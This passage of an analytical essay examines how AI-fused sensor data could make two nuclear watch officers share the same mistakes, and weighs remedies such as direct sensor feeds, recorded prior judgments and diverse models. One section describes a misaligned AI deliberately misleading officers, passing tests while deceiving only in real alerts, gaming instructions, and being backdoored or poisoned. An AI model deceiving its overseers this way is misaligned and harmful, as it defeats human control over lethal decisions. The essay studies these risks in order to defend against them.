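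Beyond this, outsiders are mostly guessing. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine sensor data in ways that reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster, but they acknowledge that much of the system is secret and that they have "connected the dots." For example, they infer from what Strategic Command has said it wants that the next version of a Navy data link will probably include AI, although its manufacturer does not mention any. They also point to work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the American nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak evidence about warning because testing a model on research problems is very different from connecting it to a missile-warning display.

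Public evidence about Russia and China is thinner still. Russia, like the United States, runs a large network that dates from the Cold War. China's is simpler, which Saltini and colleagues think makes it easier to install current technology. Participants in the Federation's workshop believed that China was moving toward a more centralized, AI-assisted style of warfare, but they had little public information about it.

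What each country believes about the others' warning and launch systems may matter as much as the systems themselves. The workshop participants worried that a government might assume the worst, that its adversary had connected its warning system directly to its launchers. An officer who believed this would have more reason to take a strange signal for the start of an attack, since an automated launch could come without any political warning.

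### What "humans decide" leaves out

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call it a valuable first step. According to the Federation, all of the five major nuclear powers except Russia have made similar political statements. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not yet made formal commitments to renounce them.

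There may be room for more talks with China on AI. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Chinese officials will not engage on nuclear arms control or missile defense but "appear more interested in the case of AI."

US law is also quite general. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." It then named three ways in which this might happen:

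- through the way weapons systems function;
- through the way forces check that messages from their commanders are genuine;
- through weakening the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

Missile warning is not on this list. A broad reading of "safeguards" could include it, but if an AI system showed the president a false attack and the president ordered a launch, the weapons would work properly, the messages would be genuine and people would turn the keys. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went somewhat further by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president's decisions as well as carrying them out. But an officer who reads out a computer's conclusion on a conference call would still count as a human in the loop.

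A promise that humans will decide therefore does not cover the information those humans are shown. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that they must. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also urges governments to turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards.

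An incident during the war with Iran illustrates the gap. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of their CNN story. One source said the report had "almost started a war." Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already flying when the error was discovered.

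Many people were involved and humans made every decision, but circulating one report to more people did not give them more evidence about the cargo. The Jerusalem Post writes that an analyst at special operations command found that AI had generated the report. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cautions that it is unclear exactly how the analyst who wrote the report used AI, or how this was discovered. If The Jerusalem Post is right, the useful discovery was the claim's source, which the other readers could not have learned by studying the claim more carefully.

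The incident concerned an intelligence report, not a missile warning, and planners had more time than a watch officer would. But it shows that chatbot text can move through a military organization as an ordinary finding.

### How several readings become one judgment

To see how this could affect a two-person rule, suppose a faulty radar reports 200 incoming missiles. The infrared satellites are working normally and have detected no launches. The design described below is hypothetical, and an actual warning system might avoid some or all of its faults.

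If the two officers have separate satellite and radar displays, either of them can see that something is wrong, because 200 missiles should each have produced a hot exhaust plume. One officer might be careless or too impressed by the radar, but the other still has the evidence to object.

Suppose an AI system merges the data before the officers see it. A good system would give a lot of weight to the fact that the satellites detected no launch. But if the system gives this too little weight, perhaps because satellites often missed small test launches in its training data, both officers inherit that misjudgment. Neither weighs the satellite data independently, so they lose the chance to reach the different judgments they might have made on their own.

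Merging can also hide disagreement between sensors. One way to combine evidence is to estimate how many times more likely each reading would be in a real attack than in a false alarm, and multiply the estimates. Suppose that one night the radar gives a reading that is 1,000 times more likely in a real attack, while the satellites detect nothing, which is only a tenth as likely in a real attack. Together, the readings favor an attack by 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 to 1. On another night, both sensors might give a modest indication of an attack, each 10 times more likely if the attack is real, which also gives 10 × 10 = 100 to 1. If the system started from odds of 100 to 1 against an attack, it would display a probability of 50% on both nights.

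An officer should react very differently to these two nights. On the first, one of the sensors is probably broken, and somebody should find out which. On the second, the sensors agree, and the officer has to judge whether the signal is strong enough. The 50% figure doesn't distinguish the two cases, so neither officer knows on the first night that the sensors need checking.

A single confidence score also makes the officers' decisions more alike. If each officer accepts any warning that scores above 90%, they will both accept a false alarm that scores 95% and reject one that scores 60%. In the earlier formula, θ, the share of officers who would accept a particular alarm, becomes 1 for alarms above the threshold and 0 for those below it, so the pair accepts exactly as many false alarms as one officer would. If the officers have different thresholds, they can disagree only about scores between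 the two.

In 1983, Petrov distrusted the computer's highest reliability rating because he knew how many checks a detection had to pass to earn it. An officer can judge a trained model's scores this way only if she knows how it produces them, and the Federation notes that even AI experts often cannot fully explain why a system produced a particular output. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it was, but that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment."

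Finally, the system might write an explanation. On the imagined night, both officers could read that a data-link fault had probably kept the satellites from reporting, and that the radar tracks matched submarines that had recently left port. In 1980, officers took the lack of sensor reports as evidence against the computer. Here, the explanation would give them a reason to dismiss that evidence before either had thought about it. If the officers questioned the system separately, they might get differently worded answers based on the same mistake and treat them as two independent sources.

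In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They did not test military officers, and asking for money is very different from explaining a radar track. Officers can also have training and procedures that donors lack, and the West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that an expert will notice when a fluent explanation is wrong.

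There is no public evidence that any country's warning center uses a language model this way. The earlier steps are closer to existing practice, because present systems already merge sensor data. Officers now have some protection because they may have other displays to look at, and because a rule-based program's designers can usually trace how it reached a result.

### A false attack that makes sense

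The false attack warnings of 1980 were easy to recognize because the failing chip sent different missile counts to different command posts and showed missiles that had supposedly landed without exploding.

A system that looks for the most plausible interpretation of its data would tend to remove such clues. If it had reconciled the conflicting counts before displaying them, the posts would all have seen the same number. If it had compared launch times with flight times, it might have dropped the missiles that had supposedly landed already and kept those that could still be in the air. Each correction would be reasonable if the attack were real, but together they could make random digits look like a coherent raid.

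The same system might instead have recognized the digits as junk and suppressed the whole warning, as its designers would want. Which would happen more often is hard to predict. But any false attack the system does report is more likely to have passed its consistency tests. Like the fingerprint search that found Brandon Mayfield, it would screen out poor imitations, so the false alarms that reached officers would closely resemble real attacks.

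In November 1979, officers saw a consistent but false picture of an attack, which people had written as a test. A generative system could produce a similar picture without anyone writing a script. Officers would then depend, as they did in 1979, on data that had not passed through the system.

### Honest error, enemy deception and a system that misleads

Two officers might see the same false picture because the AI system made a mistake, because an enemy had deceived it, or because the system was deliberately misleading them. The cause affects which other evidence would help.

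| Cause | Where the falsehood enters | Would a direct sensor feed expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error in an unfamiliar situation | In the system's interpretation of real data | Usually, if an officer looks and can interpret the feed |
| Enemy deception | In the sensors, the training data or the software | Not if the enemy has fooled the same sensor |
| A misaligned system | In what the system chooses to show | Yes, if the system cannot alter the feed |

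Honest error is the most likely of these. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that established the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, argued in the 2025 debate that nobody has the right data to train a nuclear warning system. "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" he asked. His greatest concern was a system that performed well for years in peacetime and then failed in a crisis unlike any it had handled. By then officers would have learned to trust it.

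The best AI models now solve many problems unlike those in their training, so Scharre's other claim, that AI systems cannot adapt to novelty, is no longer true in general. But his point about data still holds. Engineers can test a warning system on simulated attacks and on thousands of real rocket launches, but they have no sample of real crises to show how often it would misread one. The designers of the Soviet satellites had considered reflected sunlight and were still caught out by high clouds at the equinox.

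An enemy makes matters worse by looking for the system's weak points. The Federation's report describes changes to an input that are too small for people to notice but can fool an AI system. It also describes data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data so that the system learns to make certain mistakes. A system that errs on one input in a million may have an excellent record when inputs arrive at random, but it will err whenever an enemy finds such an input and sends it.

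A nuclear-armed enemy would have little reason to fake an attack, since it would risk provoking a real one in return. It would have more reason to hide a genuine launch, or to cause so many false alarms that officers stopped believing the display. A third party that wanted two other countries to fight might try to fake an attack, but could find this difficult if it had to produce both heat for the satellites and echoes for the radars. If the system merged these signals into one score, the third party might need to fool only one kind of sensor, well enough to push the score over the alert threshold. A good fusion system could make this harder by detecting that the heat and the echoes did not match. Much depends on whether the system treats a mismatch as a sign of possible deception or only as weaker evidence of an attack.

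A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its designers and users did not intend, could deliberately give officers false information to serve those aims. The Federation cites two findings that make this plausible. AI systems sometimes "game" their instructions, following them literally while defeating their purpose. Researchers have also studied "sleeper agents," which behave well until they encounter a hidden trigger. The Federation describes these triggers as planted by an attacker, so this finding belongs partly with enemy deception, but it shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still behave badly later.

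Failure rates from random testing do not measure the risk of deliberate deception. If a system passes 10,000 random tests without an error, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.03%. This calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests and that the system behaves the same way in both. A system that misled people only when it could tell that the situation was real would also pass all 10,000 tests, so passing would be no evidence against this kind of deception.

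Multiplying two officers' error rates does not show how often an AI system trying to deceive them would fool both. The system would choose the occasion and wording that it expected both to believe. It could also wait until the one officer who habitually checked the radar was off duty. No value of β, the share of failures that come from a common cause, accounts for this, because β is estimated by counting unintended failures.

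In nuclear warning, this is all very speculative. The rule-based programs that the United States is known to use have no aims, so they cannot mislead anyone on purpose. Deliberate deception would require a much more general system that helped produce the picture, had acquired some aim that a false picture would serve, and could tell a real alert from an exercise. It is hard even to guess what that aim might be. Some of the workshop participants worried about autonomous agents taking over nuclear systems, but one idea raised was an agent that took over and prevented a launch. A misaligned system might as easily hide a real attack as invent a false one.

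Designing today's warning centers mainly around this possibility would be a mistake. But a military that plans to use general-purpose models in the warning chain should not cite a low error rate in tests as proof that the models are honest.

### The case for letting AI help

Supporters of AI in warning can fairly reply that the human arrangement is not especially good. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who has also worked at the defense technology company Anduril, took their side in the debate with Scharre. An intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, so time spent working out what is happening leaves less time to decide what to do. Mineiro argued that if AI can recognize patterns and calculate flight paths faster, the military should use it and leave the decision to people. Neither she nor Scharre wanted AI to order a launch.

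The record supports her on speed. In November 1979, a conference call took six minutes to dismiss a false attack warning. Software that compared the display with the satellites and radars in a few seconds might have saved most of that time. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded US nuclear forces at the time of the debate, also called AI "central" to modernizing nuclear command, but stressed that human judgment would remain the final authority.

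Leaders could lose the time AI saves if faster analysis encourages them to decide faster, as participants in the Federation's workshop warned. This risk is plausible, but it depends on what leaders do with the time. A president who learns after one minute that the satellites have detected nothing is better off than one who learns it after six.

Agahi, who also takes the risks seriously, describes ways AI could make warnings more accurate. A program could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also look for patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. Either check could be useful when a tired officer may forget to make it.

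Automated checks might have caught some past false alarms. On 3 October 1979, a falling rocket body appeared on radar as a submarine-launched missile. A program that compared the radar track with a catalogue of objects in orbit might have identified it. In September 1983, the positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile fields were predictable, so a program could have warned Petrov that they were about to line up and that reflections were likely. Such checks are easy to design in hindsight, but somebody would have had to think of sunlight on high clouds beforehand. A trained model might also detect an unusual pattern that nobody had thought to check for.

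Keating reports that since the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir has upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it makes recommendations. This helps in the same way, by giving the reviewer a reason for doubt, but only if somebody acts on it.

How much an AI filter would reduce shared mistakes depends on which false alarms it removes. In the earlier example of 1,000 false alarms, 100 are convincing, and two officers would both accept about 83, nearly all from the convincing group. A filter that removed the 900 unconvincing alarms would cut false alarms by 90%, but the officers would still accept about 83. Removing only half of the convincing ones instead would cut false alarms by just 5%, yet the officers would accept about 41. So a large drop in false alarms does not by itself show that a warning center has become safer.

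The second filter would be an improvement even if officers came to trust the system so much that both accepted all 50 of the remaining convincing alarms. This is the strongest argument for AI in warning. If two officers already tend to fall for the same alarms, shared trust in the AI can't reduce their independence much further.

The calculation changes if the officers have good separate sources. Two officers who each independently accept one false alarm in ten will both accept only 10 out of 1,000. Suppose AI replaces their separate sources with a single picture and reduces the 1,000 false alarms to 50. The pair will then do worse than before if both officers accept more than 10 of those 50. The AI might also filter out a real attack, and then neither officer would see it.

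Mineiro and Scharre are therefore partly arguing about different risks. Mineiro is concerned with how quickly and accurately officers can understand what the sensors detect, which AI will probably improve in familiar conditions. Scharre is concerned with the rare case in which AI fails and people who have come to trust it may not notice. The disagreement is harder to settle because the rare case is the one that could start a war, and nobody can measure how often it would occur.

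Agahi also distinguishes recognizing a launch from recognizing a threat. A model may identify a rocket correctly but lack the political context needed to determine whether it is a test, a satellite launch or the beginning of an attack. Petrov considered such context when he asked why anyone would start a war with five missiles. A modern language model could reason about it too, but it would give both officers the same view.

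The Federation's report recommends that the military compare AI with other ways of getting the same benefit before adopting it. The alternatives can be simple. For example, the programs NORAD added in 1980 to check its outgoing messages against the underlying data did not require machine learning.

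## What could keep two officers' judgments independent?

The most direct remedy is to show the two officers different evidence, so that a fault in the merging software reaches only one of them. Other remedies change the order in which officers see information, what they tell each other, or what they learn about their own mistakes. No published experiment appears to have tested any of these remedies on pairs of serving watch officers, so the case for each rests on mathematics, past false alarms and experiments with other people.

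### The formula for two different sources

Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes two officers who see the same information. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs written by teams using different methods. An input that makes most programs written by one method fail may cause few failures among programs written by another.

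The same idea applies to officers with different sources. Let θA be the chance that an officer using source A accepts a particular false alarm, and θB the chance for an officer using source B. If they judge separately, both accept that alarm with probability θA × θB. Across all false alarms:

P(both accept) = (mean of θA × mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance measures whether θA and θB rise and fall together. It is positive if alarms that look convincing on one source tend to look convincing on the other, and negative if one source tends to be clear where the other misleads. If both officers use the same source, the covariance equals the variance and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's.

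Suppose a different one in ten false alarms fools each officer:

| Kind of false alarm | Share of all false alarms | θA | θB | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing on source A only | 10% | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.91% |
| Convincing on source B only | 10% | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91% |
| Convincing on neither | 80% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

Each officer alone still accepts 10% of false alarms. Both accept 0.1 × 0.0091 + 0.1 × 0.0091 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.0019 of them, or about 2 in 1,000, compared with 83 when the same alarms fool both officers and 10 when their errors are independent. The pair does better than it would with independent errors because the covariance is negative (−0.0081).

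This advantage shrinks quickly if the sources share weaknesses. If one in ten of the alarms that are convincing on source A are also convincing on source B, and vice versa, the pair accepts 1%, the same as if the errors were independent. If half are, the pair accepts 4.2%.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, thought that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They made the more modest claim that two methods of equal quality will nearly always differ enough to beat one method used twice. They also cited Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, where majority votes of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, even though the programs' errors were not independent. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

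Littlewood and Miller's result also applies to larger groups. If any one of five officers can stop a warning, and there are three equally good sources, the result implies that dividing the officers two, two and one among the sources is better than three, one and one. It does not apply to majority votes, where mixing methods can sometimes make a group's decisions worse.

### A direct sensor feed for one officer

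Aircraft designers give pilots instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. Dual phenomenology applies the same idea to missile warning by using two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack, and a direct feed gives the officers those separate readings. In 1979 and 1980, direct feeds showed that the reported attacks were false, and SAC afterwards told its duty officers to compare the feeds with NORAD's data before alerting the bombers.

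The officer with the direct feed may be a worse judge, since a fused picture is easier to read. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a second method can be so unreliable that it cancels the benefit of being different. But the formula suggests that the second officer can be much less accurate than the first before this happens. Suppose the officer with the fused picture accepts 10% of false alarms, mostly the convincing ones, and the officer with the direct feed accepts 30% of every kind. The pair accepts 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, compared with 8.3% for two officers who share the fused picture. The officer with the direct feed would have to accept 83% of all false alarms before the advantage disappeared.

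The greater drawback may be that an officer struggling with noisy data could also reject warnings of real attacks. A military can reduce this problem by giving the officer a simple display of one sensor system's detections instead of raw signals. The second display, the link and the training also cost money.

A direct feed gives no protection when the sensor is wrong, as the satellites were in the 1983 Petrov incident. A failed sensor can also look like one that has detected nothing, so the officer needs to see whether it is working. An upgrade can unintentionally end a feed's independence. If engineers route all sensor data through one AI program that removes noise, both officers will depend on that program even though their screens look different.

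### Judging before the AI does

An officer could also record "attack," "no attack" or "unsure" based on the sensor data before seeing the AI's conclusion. The AI then cannot influence what she notices in the data. FBI examiners similarly document a crime-scene fingerprint before looking at a candidate's print.

There is little evidence that answering before seeing AI advice helps. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey and the later experiment at West Point, everyone answered first, and some still switched to wrong answers after seeing the advice. Because nobody saw the advice before answering, the experiments cannot show whether answering first made people less likely to switch to wrong answers.

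Recording each officer's first answer is useful even if the officers later change their minds. Suppose both wrote "no attack" and then switched to "attack" after reading the same AI explanation. A commander who saw only their final answers would count two people in favor of "attack". With the full record, she could see that both had first answered "no attack" and that one AI explanation had changed both answers.

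The procedure might take a minute, and it requires data that an officer can interpret without the AI. An officer who sees only the fused picture has nothing to judge beforehand. Officers might also protect themselves by always writing "unsure," or become too attached to their first answer. The cadets and the public already rejected much correct AI advice, and a written commitment could make this worse.

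### Hiding conclusions but sharing facts

Blind verification, as used at the FBI, would keep the second officer from following the first, but its benefit is limited if both see the same information. If the second officer would otherwise always copy the first, the pair would accept 10% of false alarms in the example with a few very convincing ones. Blind verification would reduce that share to 8.3%, which is the most it could help in this example.

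Blinding is also hard in a small room, where an officer can hear a colleague's tone of voice or see her reach for the telephone. Separate rooms or command posts would help, but they make it harder for officers to share useful information.

Boeing faced a similar trade-off with the software for its 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the company decided against having separate teams write different versions because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defense against mistakes in the requirements, which could have made every version wrong. Airbus made the opposite choice and used different versions in its A320, A330 and A340.

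Watch officers could get much of the benefit of both shared information and independent judgment by sharing facts immediately and conclusions later. For example, an officer who knows that technicians are testing the radar tonight should say so at once, because the test might expose a false alarm. She can wait to say whether the alarm looks real to her until both officers have recorded a judgment. An officer who believes an alarm is false will probably be quicker to mention the test, which will reveal some of her opinion, but losing a little independence is better than withholding the fact that explains the alarm.

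After recording their judgments, the officers should talk. If one has noticed that the satellites detected nothing, the other needs to know. The record will still show what each thought before the conversation.

### Telling each officer how she did

Participants in Cymek's study monitored an automated system better when they expected individual feedback. A warning center could score each officer's recorded judgments during exercises and after real detections that turned out to be harmless. If five crews had shared the 78 possibly threatening detections of 1979 equally, each would have judged about 16 that year, enough to discuss mistakes regularly but too few to measure an officer's error rate.

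Exercises can supply more cases, but they predict performance only if they resemble what officers will meet on duty. Littlewood and colleagues stress the same condition for software tests. An officer who knows that an alarm is an exercise may check every sensor, then skip those checks on a quiet night.

A good scoring system would penalize officers both for accepting false alarms and for rejecting warnings of real attacks, based on what investigators later established. If officers lose marks only for accepting false alarms, they can get perfect scores by rejecting everything. If evaluators use the AI's conclusion as the correct answer, they will reward officers for copying it. A good system would also record how often the two partners were wrong on the same cases, because officers who each score well can still make the same mistakes.

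Feedback costs little time during an alert, but it cannot help officers who have no second source to check.

### Showing which sources disagree

A fused picture could display "radar: 200 missiles; satellites: no launches" beside its overall estimate. Officers could then see a disagreement between sensors that a single confidence score can hide. The display boards in June 1980 similarly showed the sensor indications alongside the false counts.

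Combining several answers into one can discard correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 AI models on legal questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. On about 14% of the questions, therefore, the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer. A lawyer who saw that the models disagreed would have known to look further, but not which model to believe.

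A warning center could also run its fusion software several times, leaving out a different sensor each time. If the apparent attack disappears without one radar, both officers learn that the warning depends on that radar. This would take some computing power but hardly any of the officers' time.

Such displays can themselves produce too many warnings. Satellites detect a launch minutes before most radars can see the missile, so the two should disagree at first. Littlewood and colleagues note that redundant computers sometimes disagree because of a brief hardware fault, or even when both are correct. Officers who see harmless disagreements every night will learn to ignore them. The display therefore has to account for when each sensor should detect a missile.

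A display of sensor disagreements can also fail with the AI, because a fusion program that decides which disagreements to show may hide the important one. A separate, simpler program could compare the sensors directly. As with the alerts before the Minab strike, someone must also have the duty to resolve a mismatch before the warning goes further.

### A different AI for each officer

Giving each officer a different AI system would prevent one company's programming mistake from misleading both. The worry about many decision-makers relying on one model goes back to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who analyzed it as "algorithmic monoculture." Hiring was one of their main concerns. If every employer uses the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects will be turned away everywhere.

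Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. In another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

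These percentages do not transfer directly to missile warning, because a false alarm has essentially one wrong answer, that the attack is real, while a legal or scientific question can have several. Correlations between two models' errors are more informative for missile warning, where the main concern is whether both models fail on the same alarms.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they estimated unknown quantities. At that correlation, averaging 30 models is worth about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, two models are worth about 1.26 independent ones. The result shows that a second opinion can add little, although the models were small and estimating a quantity is unlike classifying a radar track.

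Buying AI from two companies does not reliably keep the officers' judgments independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families. Replacing one model's verdicts with those of a two-stage arrangement helped most, by 10 points, when their errors were least alike, and by 3 points when their errors were most alike, though the experiment compared only six arrangements.

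*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that using models from different families did not consistently produce different errors. Still, the average error correlation between different models was 0.24, lower than the 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of one model that differed only in the random starting point of their training.

Two companies' models sometimes err differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. In Spiro's forecasting study, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. The two studies measured errors in different ways and may have used different versions of the models, so the gap only suggests that a pair's independence varies by task. That is still a good reason to test a pair of models on simulated missile warnings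 instead of assuming that their independence on other tasks will carry over.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a possible way to find pairs of models that are less likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou compressed the text that 38 models wrote in response to open-ended prompts, because texts with similar patterns take less space when compressed together. On separate tests, the pairs whose writing differed most scored 0.086 for correlated failure, where zero is the level expected by chance, while the most similar pairs scored 0.167. Even the most different pairs therefore shared more mistakes than chance would produce. The method narrows the search, but the pairs it identifies still need to be tested on actual warnings.

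Such tests need repeating. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and checks software, recommends remeasuring the correlation whenever a model changes. It cites work by Ron and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated but improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would have predicted.

More capable models can make a pair safer even if their errors become more alike. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, are both wrong 4% of the time. If two better models are each wrong 2% of the time, and the second fails in 60% of the cases where the first does, both are wrong only 1.2% of the time. A military should therefore compare pairs of models by how often both are wrong, not just by how correlated their errors are.

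Choosing different or better models cannot correct bad input, so two excellent systems that receive the same false radar data may both report an attack. The systems may also share the officers' prejudices. Spiro found that the models' errors across five subject areas resembled those that human forecasters had made before ChatGPT existed. Five areas are too few to be sure, but it would not be surprising if models trained on human writing had learned human mistakes. A second AI is probably most useful when it also uses data from a different sensor.

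### What to do when the officers disagree

An intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a submarine may take much less, so every minute of checking matters. If two officers each need a minute to record a judgment, the step takes about one minute when they work at the same time and two when they work in turn. Direct feeds may save time overall, because they can expose a false attack quickly, as in 1979.

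Separate sources can also make the pair reject more warnings of real attacks. If both officers must accept a warning, and each rejects a different 5% of the warnings of real attacks, the pair rejects 10%.

A center can soften this trade-off by treating disagreement as a separate result. With the earlier error rates (10% for false alarms and 5% for real attacks) and independent errors, the possible results are:

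| | Both accept | They disagree | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Real attack | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |

If the center dismisses a warning only when both officers reject it, the pair dismisses 0.25% of real attacks, compared with 5% for one officer. If they disagree, the center can consult a third source and meanwhile take only easily reversible steps. For example, SAC's bomber crews could start their engines and later shut them down, but nobody can recall a launched missile.

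The third source has to be quick, such as an open voice line to a sensor site. The officers would also need it often, in 18% of false alarms and 9.5% of real attacks. If it uses the same faulty data as one of the officers, it may settle the disagreement in favor of the error.

Leaders could also give officers more time by relying less on rapid retaliation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that abandoning plans for prompt nuclear counterattack could reduce the risk of miscalculation. The extra time would help with every remedy above, but a government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may consider giving up those plans too dangerous.

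### Putting "human control" into practice

The 2026 proposals are mostly about AI in nuclear operations generally, with little about pairs of officers, but several would make it easier to find out whether two officers' information is independent.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for AI-informed fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumptions that systems behave largely as designed and that militaries can test them adequately.

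Such a review could trace every item on each officer's screen back to its sensor and mark where the paths meet. It could then introduce a fault at each meeting point during an exercise and record whether both officers accept the result. This would give engineers a list of shared parts they could change to reduce the risk of common-mode failure. However, a periodic review can go out of date with the next software update.

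The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a roundtable of more than 60 people, proposes tests specific to nuclear uses of AI. These would cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation and how people and AI perform as a team under realistic conditions. Testing the team matters because officers might stop checking their direct feeds if the program is very accurate, and a test of the program alone would not detect this.

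It also proposes "firebreaks" to prevent a tool approved for a minor job from gradually taking on a more dangerous one. For example, a program that sorts satellite images could not begin assessing attacks without new review, testing and authorization. A firebreak could protect a direct feed if it required the same steps before engineers sent the feed through an AI system.

In a background paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda argues that personnel screening should expand as AI spreads into nuclear command. He cites reported cases in which people's behavior changed after they interacted with AI. Screening might identify an officer who defers to a machine too readily, but it cannot correct a display that would fool any officer.

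The Arms Control Association's proposal is more about accountability. It would require military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and what they have done about the risks. Independent auditors would check that they were following good practice. Governments may resist publishing details that could help an enemy, but auditors with security clearances could examine them in secret.

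An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. This limit would be harder to evade than a promise of human oversight, but very difficult to verify. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. Engineers completed such a series of tests for the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Nobody could run 46,000 realistic nuclear crises, so any figure for an entire command system would depend heavily on assumptions, including how independent its officers are.

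These proposals are more specific than the promises governments have made. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports no shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control." The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* notes that the major nuclear powers have not agreed how to implement or enforce the principle of human control, and that no talks on doing so were under way.

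Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, thought the greatest dangers might come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up decisions, more than from AI having direct authority over weapons. If he is right, an agreement that names the person who gives the order will be less useful than one that also protects separate sources of warning. Each country could start on its own, because it does not need an adversary's consent to keep a direct feed.

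### Missile warning and planned strikes

For nuclear warning, direct sensor feeds and displays of disagreement are the best candidates. They supply evidence immediately, and officers used both successfully in 1980. Recording separate judgments also seems feasible if it takes only a button press. Feedback belongs in exercises, where it adds no delay. A second AI could also help, particularly with its own sensor, but adding one would be a poor reason to remove a feed that bypasses AI.

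Planned targeting allows slower checks. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reports that specialists at its workshop worried less about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure than about those meant to support rapid decisions. A reviewer with several hours can assess a building before seeing the AI's label. A second reviewer, unaware of the first's conclusion, can then look for evidence missing from the original file, such as a recent photograph or an account from someone who has visited the place. This would have been a better check on the embassy in Belgrade than another comparison of the same coordinates.

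A different AI could help too, especially if it examined radar images while the first used photographs. Investigators could also tell reviewers which of their judgments had been wrong. In some cases they could do this only after a strike, and only if the military looked carefully at whom it had killed.

The right remedies depend on the time available, whatever the weapon. A Patriot crew with one minute to identify an aircraft needs the same kinds of remedies as a missile-warning center. A planned strike allows more time for review, but that advantage is lost if commanders approve targets faster than reviewers can check them. For blind review to work in planned strikes, the second reviewer needs the authority to delay approval of a target until the new evidence arrives.
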